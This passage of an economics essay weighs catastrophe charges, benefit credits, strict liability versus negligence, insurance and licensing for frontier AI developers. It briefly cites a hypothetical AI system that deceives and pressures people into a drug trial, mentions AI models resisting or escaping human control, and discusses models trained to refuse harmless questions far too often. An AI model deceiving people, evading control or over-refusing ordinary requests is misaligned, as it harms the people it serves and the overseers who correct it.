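| Full charge minus 60, but never below zero | 40 | 50 | No |

The last three policies all cost a careless developer 40, but they differ in how much the developer saves by removing the damage. It saves the full 100 with the fixed credit but only 40 with the 40% charge. The last row shows that the government has to pay out the credit even when it is larger than the charge. Many tax credits don't work that way, and a credit that could only reduce the charge to zero would remove the incentive here.

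In the reference case, this mistake could be expensive. Reducing the American charge of $340 billion by the $183 billion that American users gain would leave $157 billion, or 46% of damages. A safeguard that halved the risk would then prevent $170 billion of damage a year but save developers only $78.5 billion, so they would reject it if it cost $100 billion.

### The case for two policies

Climate policy raises a similar question, because companies that invent cleaner technology may also pollute. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) explain in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* that markets produce too much pollution and too little innovation because both affect people outside the transaction. Both problems affect technology that reduces pollution.

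They recommend putting a price on emissions and supporting research separately. The price usually matters most, and they warn that technology policy can be costly when governments use it as a substitute for pricing. A Grist post on carbon pricing makes the same case and cites studies that found combining a carbon price with research support is more cost-effective than either alone.

A discounted charge can't properly account for both damage and benefits because the discount is worth most to whoever does the most damage. In the AI example, the 60% discount saves 60 for a developer that causes damages of 100 but nothing for one that has removed all of its damage, even if both bring outsiders the same benefits.

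Climate policy is an imperfect comparison because the inventions it subsidizes usually reduce the harm, while the AI research that benefits outsiders may be the same research that creates the danger. Subsidizing AI development without a full catastrophe charge could therefore increase the risk.

AI safety research is a closer match for clean technology. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that once someone finds a better safety method, others can use it without paying. He suggests prizes and other public subsidies for such work. These would be useful even if AI brought outsiders no other benefits.

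Subsidies also waste some money because, as Jaffe and colleagues note, some of it goes to people who would have bought the technology anyway. Trained scientists are scarce in the short run, so extra research funding may partly go to higher wages instead of more research. American energy programs of the 1970s included expensive failures with breeder reactors and synthetic fuels, but a later review of two decades of government energy research found that a handful of successes justified the cost of the whole portfolio.

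Who pays for the credit also matters. If the developer takes no precaution, the government collects 100 and pays back 60, which leaves 40 to compensate people for expected damages of 100. That is enough if those people also receive the external benefits. If the benefits go to others, as might happen in the case of the farmer who never uses AI, the people at risk are undercompensated by 60. Paying the credit out of general taxes would leave the full 100 to compensate them.

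### Strict liability or negligence?

Courts can impose something like a charge by making developers pay for harm after it happens. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Legal scholars disagree about which rule suits AI, partly because of external benefits.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence, arguing that strict liability makes developers bear all the costs of their products even though they receive only part of the benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters especially for AI models with many uses. For example, a model might teach programming to many students, one of whom uses the lessons to hack into a digital wallet and steal from it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have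 to pay for the theft, even though the same lessons helped many honest students.

He considers the reply that a business should close if it can't pay for the harm it does. An English judge came close to stating the inference about revenue in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). The judge said that if the owner of a dangerous machine can't pay for its damage out of what he earns from it, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". The judge's argument has the same flaw as the modern version.

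Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven some very useful products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply. Liability also affects what companies offer while they stay in business. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse questions about those doses far too often. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

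Weil favors strict liability. He thinks developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice about it. Evidence on who benefits from innovation partly supports him, since most of the value that innovators don't keep goes to their customers.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a response to an earlier article that Ramakrishnan co-wrote, Weil (2024) accepts that AI may benefit outsiders. He argues that, even if those benefits are large, excusing developers from paying for harm makes sense only if liability would reduce the benefits by more than it reduced the risk and governments had no more precise way to reward them. Since grants, tax credits and prizes already exist, he regards excusing developers as "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy".

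Suppose two developers each take reasonable care and bring outsiders benefits of 60, but one still causes damages of 10 and the other 90. If a court finds neither negligent, the first avoids paying 10 and the second 90, so the more dangerous developer gets the larger subsidy. A court might instead find the second developer negligent for releasing its product at all, and Ramakrishnan agrees that more dangerous abilities need a stronger justification. But the court would then have to weigh the benefits itself.

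Ramakrishnan's best reply is that a general grant, however large, doesn't reduce a developer's incentive to make its model refuse the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for answering useful questions would do that. He thinks such a subsidy would be very hard to run and is unlikely to become law soon, so for now courts shouldn't assume that one exists.

The fixed credit in the precaution example can lead the developer to install a precaution that costs society more than it saves. Suppose the precaution makes the model refuse so many harmless requests that the external benefits fall from 60 to zero. It now costs society 110 (50 to install and 60 in lost benefits) and prevents only 100 of damage. With a fixed credit, the developer would still install it, paying 50 to avoid a charge of 100. If the credit fell along with the benefits, the developer would not install it. A good credit therefore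 has to depend on the benefits delivered but not on the damage done.

Negligence lets judges make some of these distinctions without a subsidy. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. Weil replies that strict liability is easier to apply, because a court doesn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Strict liability also rewards developers for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence requires them only to use established ones.

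Ramakrishnan's case is strongest for everyday harms, where one model does small amounts of good and harm in millions of separate uses. It is less relevant to extinction, since no court would be left to apply either rule. Alongside negligence liability, he wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs. He argues that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

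### Overstated benefits and disagreements about risk

A credit gives developers a reason to exaggerate external benefits. Suppose a project earns 10 before any charge, its users gain nothing beyond what they pay, and no precaution is available. If the project causes damages of 100 and creates external benefits of 60, it leaves society 30 worse off. With an accurate credit, the developer would lose 30 and cancel the project. If the developer persuaded the regulator that the benefits were 95, it would make a profit of 5 and go ahead.

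Paying developers for results makes it harder for them to exaggerate benefits. A government could award a prize for a drug once patients were using it successfully, instead of paying for a promise to discover one. But developers would wait years for the money, and many external benefits, such as fewer bugs in free software, are hard to trace to one company.

It is also hard to measure how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the risk of catastrophe, which is one reason Weil prefers liability to a tax. He notes that a carbon tax works well partly because the amount each ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk is fairly well understood.

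Developers may sincerely believe that the risk is small. If the regulator expects damages of 100 and the developer expects 30, the threat of paying for actual damage won't persuade the developer to spend 50 on a precaution, but a charge set in advance at the regulator's figure would.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release a product to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. Testing reveals more about the harm but also exposes people to it. In their model, a tax charged in advance can lead to the right decision about full release, but an optimistic developer may still test the product on too many people.

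The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer really believed. But the corrected tax is lower for pessimists, so developers would pretend to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct regulation solves the problem in their model. The regulator allows either immediate release or a test of limited size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. It needs to know the likely costs and benefits to society, but not the developer's private beliefs.

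The result depends on tests being informative. A trial with a few thousand users might reveal bad medical advice, but it might not reveal whether an AI would resist human control in a situation that never came up during the trial. The economic model also assumes that the seller captures everything users gain and that outsiders receive no benefits, so it doesn't show how to reward benefits.

### When a company can't pay

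*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that lawsuits can't give companies enough financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets.

Suppose the expected damages of 100 come from a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000, and the developer has assets of 2,000. The developer expects to pay 1% of 2,000, or 20, so it won't spend 50 on the precaution. Its limited assets have the same effect as a charge of 20% of damages, even though it is legally liable for all of them.

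The shortfall would be far greater for extinction. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, so handing over the entire company would cover about 0.04% of the $3,400 trillion value of American lives.

Weil proposes making developers pay extra when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected damages are $2 billion, so each victim receives an additional $20 million.

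These sums are large enough only if nearly every system this dangerous first causes a smaller harm that ends up in court. If one in ten does, developers expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Weil acknowledges that the method fails when smaller harms are unlikely to come first. He also suggests requiring developers to buy an amount of insurance that depends on how dangerous their models could be. Insurers would charge for the risk in advance, though they couldn't pay for an extinction either.

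### Charging for a project or licensing it

A charge collected in advance doesn't depend on what a company could pay after a disaster. But because of the fixed-cost problem, it can shut down worthwhile projects. A government could instead require a license for each large project and grant it if the total benefits exceed the total costs.

Suppose a project earns its developer 30 before any charge or safety spending. Users gain 60 beyond the price they pay, and outsiders gain 10. The damages are 100 unless the developer spends 50 on a precaution.

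| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit, with a full charge and a credit of 10 | −60 | −10 |
| Net value to society | 0 | 50 |

The developer would lose money either way, so it would cancel a project that could have been worth 50 to society. A licensing regulator would approve the project on condition that the developer took the precaution. Consumer surplus didn't lower the charge per unit, but it counts here because the decision is whether the service should exist.

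But if a safer design or a short delay would give a net value of 70, the regulator should refuse the license.

To decide on a license, a regulator needs to know how much users gain, in addition to the estimates of damages and external benefits it needs to set the charge and the credit. Estimates of users' gains from AI range from $25 billion to $280 billion a year. Developers would have a strong reason to exaggerate those gains, since the whole project would depend on one decision. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that companies may also find it easier to influence a single agency than courts across many states.

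A license on its own gives a developer no reason to be safer than the license requires. Weil argues that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do and are poorly placed to push them toward new safety methods. A charge on the remaining risk would give developers a reason to exceed the license's requirements.

For instance, if the precaution left damages of 20, the project would still have a net value of 30. A charge of 20 would give the developer a reason to reduce the damage further, but would increase its loss from 10 to 30. To keep the project open, someone would have to pay the developer at least 30, in an amount that didn't depend on the remaining damage. Users gain 60, so they could provide the money, perhaps through a fixed access fee. If taxpayers provided it, they would be paying a company to expose them to risk, which many would reasonably resent.

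The two methods also differ in how easily a government can correct a mistake. If a charge on everyday harms is too low, the government can raise it the following year. If it wrongly refuses a license, people lose the benefits until it reconsiders. But the government may not be able to undo a wrong approval, because revoking the license won't help if the model has already been stolen or has escaped human control.
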